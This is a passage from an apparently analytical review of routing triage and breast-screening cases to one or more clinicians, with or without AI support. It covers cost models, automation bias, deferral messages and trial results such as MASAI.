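Experience also mattered. Pathologists who handled at least ten breast biopsies a week were wrong 21.5% of the time on their own and 14.3% of the time when their second and third readers were equally experienced.

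Even with second opinions, disagreement remained highest for atypia, a category between benign and cancerous. Single pathologists disagreed with the experts on 52.2% of these biopsies, and the rate stayed above 34% under every second-opinion strategy. The disagreement is partly about where one category ends and the next begins. The test set had a much larger share of difficult biopsies than ordinary practice does, so the overall error rates are higher than a laboratory should expect.

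### Predicting disagreement

A system could instead learn which cases clinicians will dispute before any of them has seen the patient. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, did this with photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for eye damage caused by diabetes. They measured disagreement as the chance that two grades drawn at random from those on record differ:

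U = 1 − Σ pₗ², over every grade l

Here pₗ is the share of doctors who gave grade l. If two doctors choose grade 1 and one chooses grade 3, U is 1 − (4/9 + 1/9), or 0.44. If all three agree, U is 0.

Raghu and colleagues proved that training a classifier to predict the spread of grades, then calculating U from its output, overestimates disagreement when doctors have information the classifier lacks. Suppose two equal-sized groups of patients have identical photographs but different medical histories. Every doctor grades the first group 1 and the second group 3. The doctors never disagree, so U is 0 for every patient. A classifier given only the photograph predicts an even split between the grades, which gives a U of 0.5. A model trained on the disagreement itself would correctly predict 0.

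The direct model was only modestly better at picking out the disputed photographs, with an AUC of 78.1% compared with 76.6% for the best classifier. Raghu and colleagues also used a smaller set of photographs that many doctors had graded alone and three had then discussed until they agreed. The direct model ranked these by how far the individual grades lay from the agreed one, and did about as well as a ranking based on five doctors' grades. The classifiers did about as well as a ranking based on four doctors' grades. Either method could therefore sort a queue reasonably well before a doctor looked at it.

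However, a model trained to predict disagreement would treat a patient whom every clinician misjudges the same way as an easy case. In the cost example, two independent clinicians would disagree about 18% of urgent patients. If they both miss the same 5%, they disagree about only 10%, so a second opinion looks less necessary even though more patients go undetected. As with routers, later outcomes would be a better training target where the records include them.

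*CheXthought* (2026) trained a model on chest X-rays that between 2 and 36 people had each read independently. The model predicted an average disagreement rate of 36.0%, and the true rate was 31.8%. These averages don't show whether the model can identify the X-rays that readers disagree about, because a model that gave every X-ray a score of 36% would have the same average. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) uses disagreement to decide how much each case counts when testing a classifier, not to route cases.

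*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) varies the panel from case to case, but its "specialists" are language models prompted to play different medical roles. The system accepts their answer when they clearly agree, falls back on a generalist when none has the right expertise, and weighs their arguments when they conflict. Their unanimity is weaker evidence of a correct answer than unanimity among clinicians, because the models in Zöller and colleagues' study often made the same mistakes.

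### Conditions for asking more than one

Under the "anyone" rule, adding a second clinician to the first is worthwhile when:

p × c × U > f + (1 − p) × a × O

In this formula, p is the chance that the patient is urgent, c is the share of urgent patients whom only the second clinician would catch, and a is the share of non-urgent patients whom only the second would rate as urgent. U and O are the losses from under-triage and over-triage, and f is the loss from the consultation itself, including any delay. If the clinicians' errors are independent, the left side for the example patient is 0.08 × 0.09 × 150 = 1.08 and the right side is 0.5 + 0.92 × 0.1275 × 2 = 0.73, so the second opinion is worthwhile. If both clinicians would miss the same 5% of urgent patients, c falls to 0.05 and the left side to 0.60, so the second opinion is no longer worthwhile.

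A triage system should therefore ask more than one clinician only when all of these hold:

1. The inequality is satisfied, and the panel also costs less than treating the patient as urgent without asking anyone.
2. The estimate of c comes from cases that both clinicians judged. Multiplying their separate error rates assumes independence, which the mammography data contradict.
3. The clinicians are about equally accurate on this kind of case, if they are to decide by majority. Otherwise the system should weight their votes or ask the best one alone. Under the "anyone" rule, a less accurate clinician can still be worth adding if the inequality holds.
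4. Each clinician answers before seeing the others' opinions.
5. The service has chosen the aggregation rule in advance, according to which mistake does more harm.

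## Should clinicians be asked together or in turn?

A service that seeks two opinions on a case has to decide when to ask for each and what to show each clinician. The timing affects how long the patient waits and can also change the answers, because clinicians who know a colleague's answer, or the software's, may stop judging independently. The evidence on this comes mostly from experiments with written cases or stored images, where no patient's care depended on the result.

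There are three basic designs:

- The system sends the case to both clinicians at once. Each answers alone, and the system combines the answers.
- The system sends the case to one clinician and asks a second only if the first answer leaves the decision open. Under "urgent if anyone says urgent", an "urgent" settles the case, so only a "not urgent" leads to a second request.
- The clinicians discuss the case until they agree, ideally after each has recorded an answer alone.

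### The cost of waiting

Take the patient with an 8% chance of being urgent, and two clinicians who each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 and make independent mistakes. Each consultation costs 0.5 units, which here covers the clinician's time but not the patient's wait. The chance that the first clinician says "urgent" is:

(0.08 × 0.90) + (0.92 × 0.15) = 0.072 + 0.138 = 0.21

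Asking in turn avoids the second consultation in those 21% of cases, which saves 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.105 units per case. The final decisions are the same either way. But if each reply takes 10 minutes, the other 79% of patients wait 10 minutes longer, which adds 7.9 minutes on average across all patients. Asking both at once is better when a minute of delay counts for more than 0.105 ÷ 7.9, or about 0.013 units.

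That average combines very different waits for urgent and non-urgent patients. Asking in turn delays urgent patients by only 1 minute on average, because the first clinician catches 90% of them straight away, but it delays non-urgent patients by 8.5 minutes. If delay harmed only urgent patients, each minute would have to do about 1.3 units of harm per urgent patient before asking the clinicians together was worthwhile.

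That is high but not absurd. Suppose under-triage does 150 units of harm because it leaves an urgent patient in the waiting room for two hours, and the harm builds up evenly. Each minute of waiting then adds 1.25 units, and the two designs are almost equally good. For a condition that gets worse faster than that, the system should ask both clinicians at once.

### When clinicians are busy

The 10-minute reply time holds only if a clinician is free. When clinicians are busy, each extra request lengthens the wait for the next one. In a simple textbook queue, where requests arrive at random and consultations vary in length, the average time to a reply is the average consultation length divided by the share of time the clinician is free. If consultations average 10 minutes, a reply takes 20 minutes on average when the clinician is busy half the time, and 100 minutes when the clinician is busy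 90% of the time.

If two clinicians do only these consultations, a system that asks them in turn and alternates who goes first sends each of them 10.5% fewer requests than one that asks both every time.

| Share of time busy, if asking at once | Average wait, asking at once | Average wait, asking in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 80% | 50 minutes | 63 minutes |
| 90% | 100 minutes | 92 minutes |
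| 95% | 200 minutes | 120 minutes |

Above about 88% load, asking in turn is faster and also uses less clinician time. The table understates the delay from asking at once, because it assumes both replies arrive after the average wait. In practice the decision often has to wait for the slower reply, so asking in turn would become faster at a lower load than the table shows.

The extra requests also delay other patients, including those who need only one opinion. A fixed consultation cost of 0.5 does not include this delay. A service could raise the cost as the queue grows, so that the system switches to asking clinicians in turn when the department is busy.

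### What a discussion would have to achieve

Two such clinicians would disagree about roughly 249 of every 1,000 patients like this one. About 14 would be urgent patients whom only one clinician had recognised, and the other 235 would be false alarms. The "anyone" rule treats all 249 as urgent. If the clinicians discussed these cases, they could clear up some of the false alarms, but one could also talk the other out of a correct alarm.

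Suppose a discussion adds a loss of 0.5 units per clinician, and each over-triage counts as a loss of 2 and each under-triage as a loss of 150. Clearing up every false alarm would avoid a loss of 469 units, and the discussions would add 249. The net gain of 220 units would outweigh one more under-triaged patient but not two, and no real discussion would clear up every false alarm. Discussion makes more sense in breast screening, where a false alarm is more serious and the decision can wait.

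Discussing a case before anyone has recorded an answer is even riskier. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that early opinions can sway later ones so strongly that a group gets stuck on a wrong answer.

### What the second request gives away

If the system asks a second clinician only after the first answers "not urgent", the request itself reveals that answer. The answer lowers the chance that the example patient is urgent from 8% to about 1%, so a second clinician who knows it has good reason to be less vigilant. But the "anyone" rule has already taken the first answer into account, and it requires the second clinician to judge the case as if that answer didn't exist.

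Berger and colleagues model this kind of influence by assuming that a follower copies the leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. If under-triage carries a loss of 150 units and the second clinician never copies, asking in turn has an expected loss of 1.53, compared with 1.63 for asking both at once. If the second clinician copies the first 12% of the time, asking in turn no longer has an advantage, even before counting any delay. At 37%, treating every such patient as urgent without asking anyone would have a lower expected loss than asking in turn.

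A service could hide the first clinician's answer from the second by also sending the second some cases that the first rated urgent, but this would reduce the saving.

### Asking a second person when the first disagrees with the AI

Berger, Kurvers and colleagues' hybrid confirmation tree is a design for asking in turn that gives the software a vote:

1. A clinician and the software each judge the case independently.
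2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second clinician decides.

If h is the chance that a clinician is right, m is the chance that the software is right, and all mistakes are independent, then:

accuracy = h·m + h²·(1 − m) + (1 − h)·m·h

clinicians needed per case = 2 − [h·m + (1 − h)·(1 − m)]

With h and m both at 85%, the tree is right 93.9% of the time, the same as a majority vote of three clinicians. But the tree needs only 1.26 clinicians per case, while the vote needs 2.26 even if it stops as soon as two agree.

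Berger and colleagues tested the tree by recombining answers that people and AI models had already given in six datasets, two of them on skin cancer. The tree beat a three-person majority vote in all six, by margins ranging from 2.3 percentage points for predicting whether defendants would be rearrested to 10.4 points for diagnosing skin cancer from magnified images. It also needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions than that vote and did better than votes of 15 people.

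However, the software alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets, so adding people made the results worse. These data therefore support the tree only where a service has other reasons to want a person's agreement on every decision. The people who broke the ties also didn't know there was a tie when they answered, whereas a real second clinician would know.

In triage, the outcome depends heavily on the cut-off that turns the software's probability into a vote. With a cut-off of 5%, the software's vote for the example patient is "urgent", so a "not urgent" from the first clinician always brings in the second, as under the "anyone" rule. With a cut-off of 50%, the software's vote is "not urgent", and the patient counts as urgent only if both clinicians say so, which would miss 19% of urgent patients like this one. Berger and colleagues' main results use the cut-off that gives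 the highest accuracy. A triage service that chose its cut-off the same way could easily end up requiring both clinicians to say "urgent", which is the more dangerous rule.

The tree also assigns a clinician to every case. It saves work compared with a panel, but not compared with a system that decides easy cases without a clinician.

### What happens when the system says it is deferring

Most studies of deferral assume that clinicians judge a deferred case as they would any other. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with 198 members of the public, who looked for animals in wildlife camera photographs on which software had deferred. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told that the software had deferred, possibly because they expected a hard picture and looked more carefully.

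Showing the software's prediction as well cancelled out the benefit. The photographs that were difficult for the software were also difficult for people, so its wrong predictions appeared where people were least sure. When the software was wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a more worrying effect among 259 clinicians. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute breathing failure and chose treatments for up to three causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease). The software gave a separate prediction for each cause. In one group, the researchers replaced its wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you".

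| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Message that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The message eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that it expressed no opinion, yet many may still have read it as a "no". Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen drew attention to the other causes. This could explain the difference from the wildlife experiment, where there was only one question about each photograph. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such software in practice and by 2 points among those who had, though the two groups also differed in age and training.

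A change of this size could cancel the benefit of asking two clinicians. If a deferral message lowered each clinician's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80, two clinicians with otherwise independent mistakes would both miss 4% of urgent patients instead of 1%. In the example, asking two stops being worthwhile once both miss about 2.7%. A triage screen that shows "heart attack: unlikely" next to "sepsis: deferred" would recreate the conditions of this experiment, so a service should test its own wording before using it.

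### AI as the first or second opinion

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see a language model's diagnoses either before or after giving their own. The physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour, and graders scored their diagnoses, reasoning and next steps.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
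| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Clinicians scored higher with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. Clinicians did score 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, when the AI gave its opinion first. A case took more than ten minutes in either order, which is far too long for a triage desk. The trial used a version of GPT-4 that is now well out of date.

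The AI also changed its answers after receiving the clinician's. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it had not. The trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), reports that the prompt had told the model to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answers. A service that wants an independent opinion from a language model therefore has to keep the clinician's answers out of the input.

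Other evidence on order is mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies and found only one that compared the two orders, which also favoured showing the AI's advice first. But in legal experiments, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that when the AI was wrong, people were more accurate if they judged before seeing its answer. Both results would make sense if seeing the AI's answer first makes people follow it more, since that helps when the AI is usually right and does harm when it is wrong.

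### How the AI's mistakes spread through a panel

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* measured it in 2025 among 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those offered error-free advice scored 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of both groups chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

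Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced clinicians too, though less often. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave readers a reason to trust the rest. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which reports an experiment with pathology professionals, also found that more experienced people relied less on the AI, although this can mean ignoring good advice too.

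*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reported more reassuring results. In this 2026 trial using written kidney cases, AI raised clinicians' accuracy from 37.2% to 57.5%, and clinicians rarely dropped a correct answer after seeing the AI's. But a keynote described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reported that 227 radiologists gained nothing on average from AI help because they gave its output too little weight.

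A panel, though, should be judged by how often its clinicians miss the same patient, rather than by the average effect on each clinician. Suppose the software and two clinicians, all working separately, each miss 100 of 1,000 urgent patients. If all the mistakes are independent, both clinicians will miss about 10 of the same patients.

Now suppose both clinicians see the software's answer, and each copies it half the time. Among the software's 100 misses, each clinician misses 55, and they both miss about 30. Among the other 900 patients, each misses 45, and they both miss about 2. Each clinician still misses 100 patients in total, but they now share about 32 of those misses instead of 10. If only one of them had seen the software's answer, they would still share 10.

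Copying the software's answer does more harm in deferred cases. When patients have an 8% chance of being urgent, the software's most likely answer is "not urgent" for all of them, so it is wrong about every urgent one. If each clinician copies that answer one time in ten, each misses 19% of these urgent patients instead of 10%, and both miss 3.6% instead of 1%. The expected loss from asking two clinicians rises from 1.63 to 1.90, which is more than the 1.84 from treating the patient as urgent without asking anyone.

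A panel should therefore include at least one clinician who answers without seeing the software's prediction, and on deferred cases it is safer if nobody sees it until everyone has answered. This will be hardest to keep up when the department is busy. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which time limits made clinicians less accurate on their own, but relying on the AI made up for the lost accuracy. This reliance helps with speed, but it probably makes a panel's answers least independent at the busiest times.

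### Choosing what to show each clinician

Even if clinicians don't see the software's prediction, someone must decide what else to show them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to choose an expert and a piece of advice for that expert together. Advice can be any extra information that carries a penalty for using it, such as a retrieved document or another data field. For each expert, the system finds the option with the lowest expected loss, including the option of no advice, and then picks the expert whose best option has the lowest loss.

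The same advice can be worth getting for one clinician and not for another. In the earlier example with three clinicians, suppose under-triage carries a loss of 50 units. Getting a summary of the patient's old records carries a loss of 0.2 units and would raise any clinician's sensitivity to 0.98.

| Clinician | Expected cost without the summary | With the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1.18 | 1.06 |
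| General practitioner | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| Emergency physician | 1.38 | 1.46 |

The nurse is the best choice without the summary, but the general practitioner is the best choice with it. The emergency physician already misses so few urgent patients that the summary isn't worth adding. A system that chose the clinician before deciding whether to include the summary would send the case to the nurse and miss the best combination, the general practitioner with the summary.

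Training a system to choose both the expert and whether to give advice can make it pick the wrong expert. Suppose one expert has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and another has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. Montreuil and colleagues prove that training with a natural objective, which multiplies a routing part by an advice part, can lead the system to pick the second expert instead, because the first expert's unused 0.90 option counts against it.

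The paper's method estimates how often each combination of expert and advice goes wrong by comparing it with one reference expert who has no advice. For example, if the reference is wrong in 20% of cases, and a combination is wrong in 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, the combination's error rate is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 20%. The reference's result is known for every training case, so cases with missing advice still contribute to the estimate. The method had the lowest average loss at every tested penalty for using advice, but the tests used a fact-checking dataset and a dataset of sensitive personal attributes, and involved no clinicians. The method also chooses only one expert per case, and a version for panels would have to account for the risk that a shared summary leads all the members to the same mistake.

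### Correcting an answer after it arrives

A clinician who is often wrong can still be useful if the mistakes are predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* describes a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. An ordinary router would stop paying for its forecasts, but subtracting the usual excess would make them useful. The system in that paper chooses a correction formula before it buys an answer, applies the formula to that answer, and learns from the outcome. Early on, the formula is poor and makes good experts look bad, so the system allows for this when deciding whom to ask. On four test streams of data, it had lower total costs than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged.

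In triage, this could help when a nurse consistently rates patients one level too urgent on a five-level scale. It would do little for a yes-or-no answer, since the only possible correction is to reverse it. The method also assumes that asking for an answer does not affect the outcome, which is true of weather forecasts but not of triage ratings. Quick treatment can make a correct "urgent" rating look like a mistake, as in the emergency records that Brown and colleagues used, and the system would learn to lower it.

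## What have screening trials shown about varying the number of readers?

Unlike most of the studies described so far, the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening tested triage in women's actual care. Software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each woman's mammogram, and their decision determined whether she had further tests. The researchers then counted the cancers diagnosed over the following two years.

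### How MASAI worked

The trial ran at four screening sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. After each woman's mammogram, a computer assigned her at random to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. It assigned 105,934 women, and only 172 others opted out. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the steps in the AI group:

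1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to read the images first and switch the marks on afterwards.
4. They then cleared the woman, recalled her, or sent a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

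Radiologists had instructions to recall women whose scores were in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they were not simply following the software.

The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read. They knew which group they were reading, which could have affected how carefully they looked.

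In the AI group, 7.2% of examinations scored 10, so more than nine in ten had a single reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that, in other screening data, the trial's version of the software gave a 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers. If the share was similar in MASAI, screening found cancer in about 8% of the women who scored 10 and in about 1 in 1,100 of those who scored lower.

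This rule is much simpler than those used by the routers in earlier sections. The software estimated the risk of cancer, but not how much a second radiologist would add.

### The results

Hernström and colleagues reported the first five results in the table. The last three come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

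| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

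The AI group had 44% fewer readings and 76 more detected cancers, with only seven more false alarms. Detection rose by 20% in the interim analysis and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gain grew because the radiologists got used to the software and perhaps came to trust it more. Greater trust would help while the software is usually right, but it could also make automation bias worse.

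A 44% cut in readings frees much less than 44% of a radiologist's time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that halving the number of readings would have a low to moderate effect on total workload at Norwegian breast centres. A reading takes only 30 to 60 seconds, and radiologists there also examine patients with symptoms.

### Why interval cancers matter

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. MASAI's definition also included cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, interval cancers make up around 30% of cancers in screened women and have a relatively poor prognosis. Some grow quickly after the mammogram, some don't show up on it, and some are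 visible but the reader misses them.

The detection rate alone is a poor test of a system that removes readers, because it doesn't count the cancers that the remaining readers miss. It can also rise because screening finds more slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis), which leads to unnecessary treatment. If the extra cancers are dangerous ones caught early, fewer women should later be diagnosed with cancer between screenings (interval cancers).

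The early results from MASAI were good. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small, and the lowest grade of the main in situ type, which is the most likely to be overdiagnosed, did not increase.

The main test was for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method was no more than 20% worse than the old one. To show this, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two interval cancer rates had to stay below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

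The trial passed narrowly. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. If the same total had been split evenly, the upper limit of the confidence interval would have been about 1.34, and the trial would have failed.

This is good evidence that AI-supported reading does not cause a large rise in interval cancers, but weak evidence that it prevents them. ecancer reported that AI-supported reading "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, but the data are also compatible with an 18% increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls the fall non-significant. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives an absolute fall of 0.21 per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

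The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is less reassuring than it looks. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

AI group: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Standard group: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Sensitivity can rise even if screening misses as many cancers as before. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement comes from the extra detections.

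In total, the AI group had 65 more cancers than the standard group, although random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same number. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, some might never have caused symptoms, and some of the difference could be chance. Results from later screening rounds would help distinguish between these explanations. MASAI has not reported whether fewer women died in the AI group.

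### What MASAI cannot show

The trial both removed the second reader from most examinations and gave radiologists the software's scores and marks. Reducing the number of readings is very unlikely to have increased the number of cancers found, so the increase probably came from the scores and marks.

The scores and marks may have hidden a loss in cancer detection from removing readers. The AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women. The scores and marks might have added 1.4 while removing readers had no effect, or they might have added 2.0 while removing readers lost 0.6. MASAI's results fit both possibilities. A trial could separate the two effects by comparing four groups, with each change alone, both together and neither.

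Even without the marks, seeing the score could have changed how radiologists read. Hernström and colleagues intended this, so that readers would be more alert to cancer when the score was high and less inclined to raise false alarms when it was low. But both readers of a high-scoring examination had seen the same score, so their opinions were not fully independent.

MASAI also compared AI-supported reading with only one alternative, two readers for every examination. No group had one reader with AI support for every examination, so the trial can't show whether the second reading of the 3,800 examinations scoring 10 was worthwhile. Dropping those second readings would have cut the AI group's readings by about another 6%. The trial also can't show whether the software selected the right examinations for a second reading. To test that, researchers would have to compare the examinations it selected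 with the same number picked at random.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives some reason to doubt those choices. It found that the version used in the trial gave a score of 10 to only 45.0% of examinations that preceded an interval cancer. A newer version gave a 10 to more of the examinations in which screening had found cancer (93.5%), but to no more of those that preceded an interval cancer (44.5%). Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women who went on to have an interval cancer would have had only one reader, though a second reader would not have found all of those cancers.

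The setting was also narrow. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, involved fairly experienced radiologists, and recorded no data on ethnicity. England has since launched a larger trial, EDITH, set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

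### Other ways to share out the reading

Four other studies divided the work differently.

- **PRAIM, Germany.** Two radiologists still read every examination. The software labelled 56.7% of examinations "normal". It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%, which alerted a radiologist who was about to clear one of them. The results are in Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.
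- **ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden.** The software took the place of one of the two radiologists, and could send an examination to a consensus meeting by itself.
- **The Capital Region of Denmark.** One radiologist read the examinations with low scores, and two read the rest with AI support. Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, compared the results with those from before the software arrived.
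- **AITIC, Spain.** The software cleared low-risk examinations with no reader, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports the results, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026.

The table compares each arrangement with ordinary double reading, which comes second in each pair of figures.

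| Study | Women | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalls per 1,000 | Change in readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | 461,818 | 6.7 and 5.7 | 37.4 and 38.3 | None |
| ScreenTrustCAD | 55,581 | 4.7 and 4.5 | 4% fewer | About half |
| Denmark | 118,997 | 8.2 and 7.0 | 24.6 and 30.9 | 33.5% fewer |
| AITIC | 31,301 | 7.3 and 6.3 | 55 and 48 | 63.6% fewer |

All four arrangements found at least as many cancers as double reading, but each comparison has a weakness that MASAI's random assignment avoided.

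In PRAIM, radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for examinations labelled "normal" and switched to their usual software for harder ones, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the AI viewer and 6.0 without it. Eisemann and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for this selection, which increased the gap from 0.4 to 1.0 per 1,000. The correction is reasonable, but more than half of the reported gain depends on a statistical model.

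About 0.6 of that extra 1.0 was in situ cancer, a much larger share than in MASAI. PRAIM was published without interval cancer results, so it could not show how much of the increase was overdiagnosis.

The safety net is still an attractive design, because the radiologist judges the images before seeing the alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. PRAIM also shows that software can change how much attention an examination gets without changing the number of readers. Median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations labelled "normal" and 30 seconds for those with no label or alert.

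ScreenTrustCAD is the clearest test of software as a second reader because two radiologists and the software all assessed the same examinations, which let the researchers compare different pairs of readers. One radiologist plus the software found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists didn't see the software's results before giving their own, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, so their assessments were independent of the software's. But a second radiologist always read the images too, so the study can't show how a radiologist reads when they know that no other person will check their work.

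Software can also add readers. In the British GEMINI study, if the radiologists decided against a recall but the software recommended one, two or three senior readers reviewed the case. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the first readers couldn't see the software's result, while the senior readers could see the areas it had marked. Of these designs, this one is closest to sending a doubtful case to a panel.

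In the Danish comparison, the median gap between screenings rose by 18%, from 845 days before the software was introduced to 993 days afterwards. Detection also rose by 18%. More cancers have time to develop in a longer gap, so the delay could explain much of the rise in detection, although it would not explain the fall in recalls.

The Danish programme also raised its cut-off for single reading partway through, from a score of 5 to 7. Recalls kept falling, but the share of invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes dropped from 85.5% to 70.2%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2024). The numbers were small, so the drop may be due to chance, but a service should look for this kind of change when it removes readers from more cases.

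### Clearing examinations with no reader

AITIC reduced human reading the most, with software clearing about two-thirds of examinations. Cancer detection still rose, but recalls also rose, by about seven for each extra cancer detected. Clearing examinations can't increase recalls, so the rise must have come from how radiologists read the remaining third with AI support. As in MASAI, the effect of using fewer readers is hard to separate from the effect of AI support.

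The difference in detection had a p-value below 0.001, which would be impossible with two separate groups of this size, so the same examinations must have gone through both arrangements. If so, radiologists also read the examinations that the software cleared, and no woman was sent home based on the software's result alone.

Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the examinations labelled "normal". Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. However, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations with that label, and these would have been missed. The true number could be higher, because the radiologists could see the label and may have looked less carefully.

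In a larger check, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* looked at the 70% of past Norwegian examinations that the software scored lowest. These examinations included 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found, or about one for every 9,500 examinations in the full set, and 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers. Two radiologists had already cleared the women with these interval cancers, and the software would have cleared them too.

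### From mammograms to emergency triage

Hospitals could copy MASAI's method. A computer would randomly assign patients to usual care or to a system in which software scores each patient on arrival and the score sets the number of clinicians. Researchers would then count serious misses in both groups, including those among patients seen by only one clinician.

Such a trial could be much smaller than MASAI. The precision of the comparison depends mainly on the number of misses, and MASAI recorded about 175 interval cancers among over 100,000 women. At the 3.3% under-triage rate that Sax and colleagues measured in California, about 5,300 visits would yield 175 under-triaged patients.

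MASAI's results are harder to transfer to triage than its method, because so few women in screening have cancer. The women who had a single reader had roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of a cancer that screening would find. Those whose chance was about 8%, similar to the example patient's chance of being urgent, all had two readers. The trial therefore does not support sending a patient like that to one clinician.

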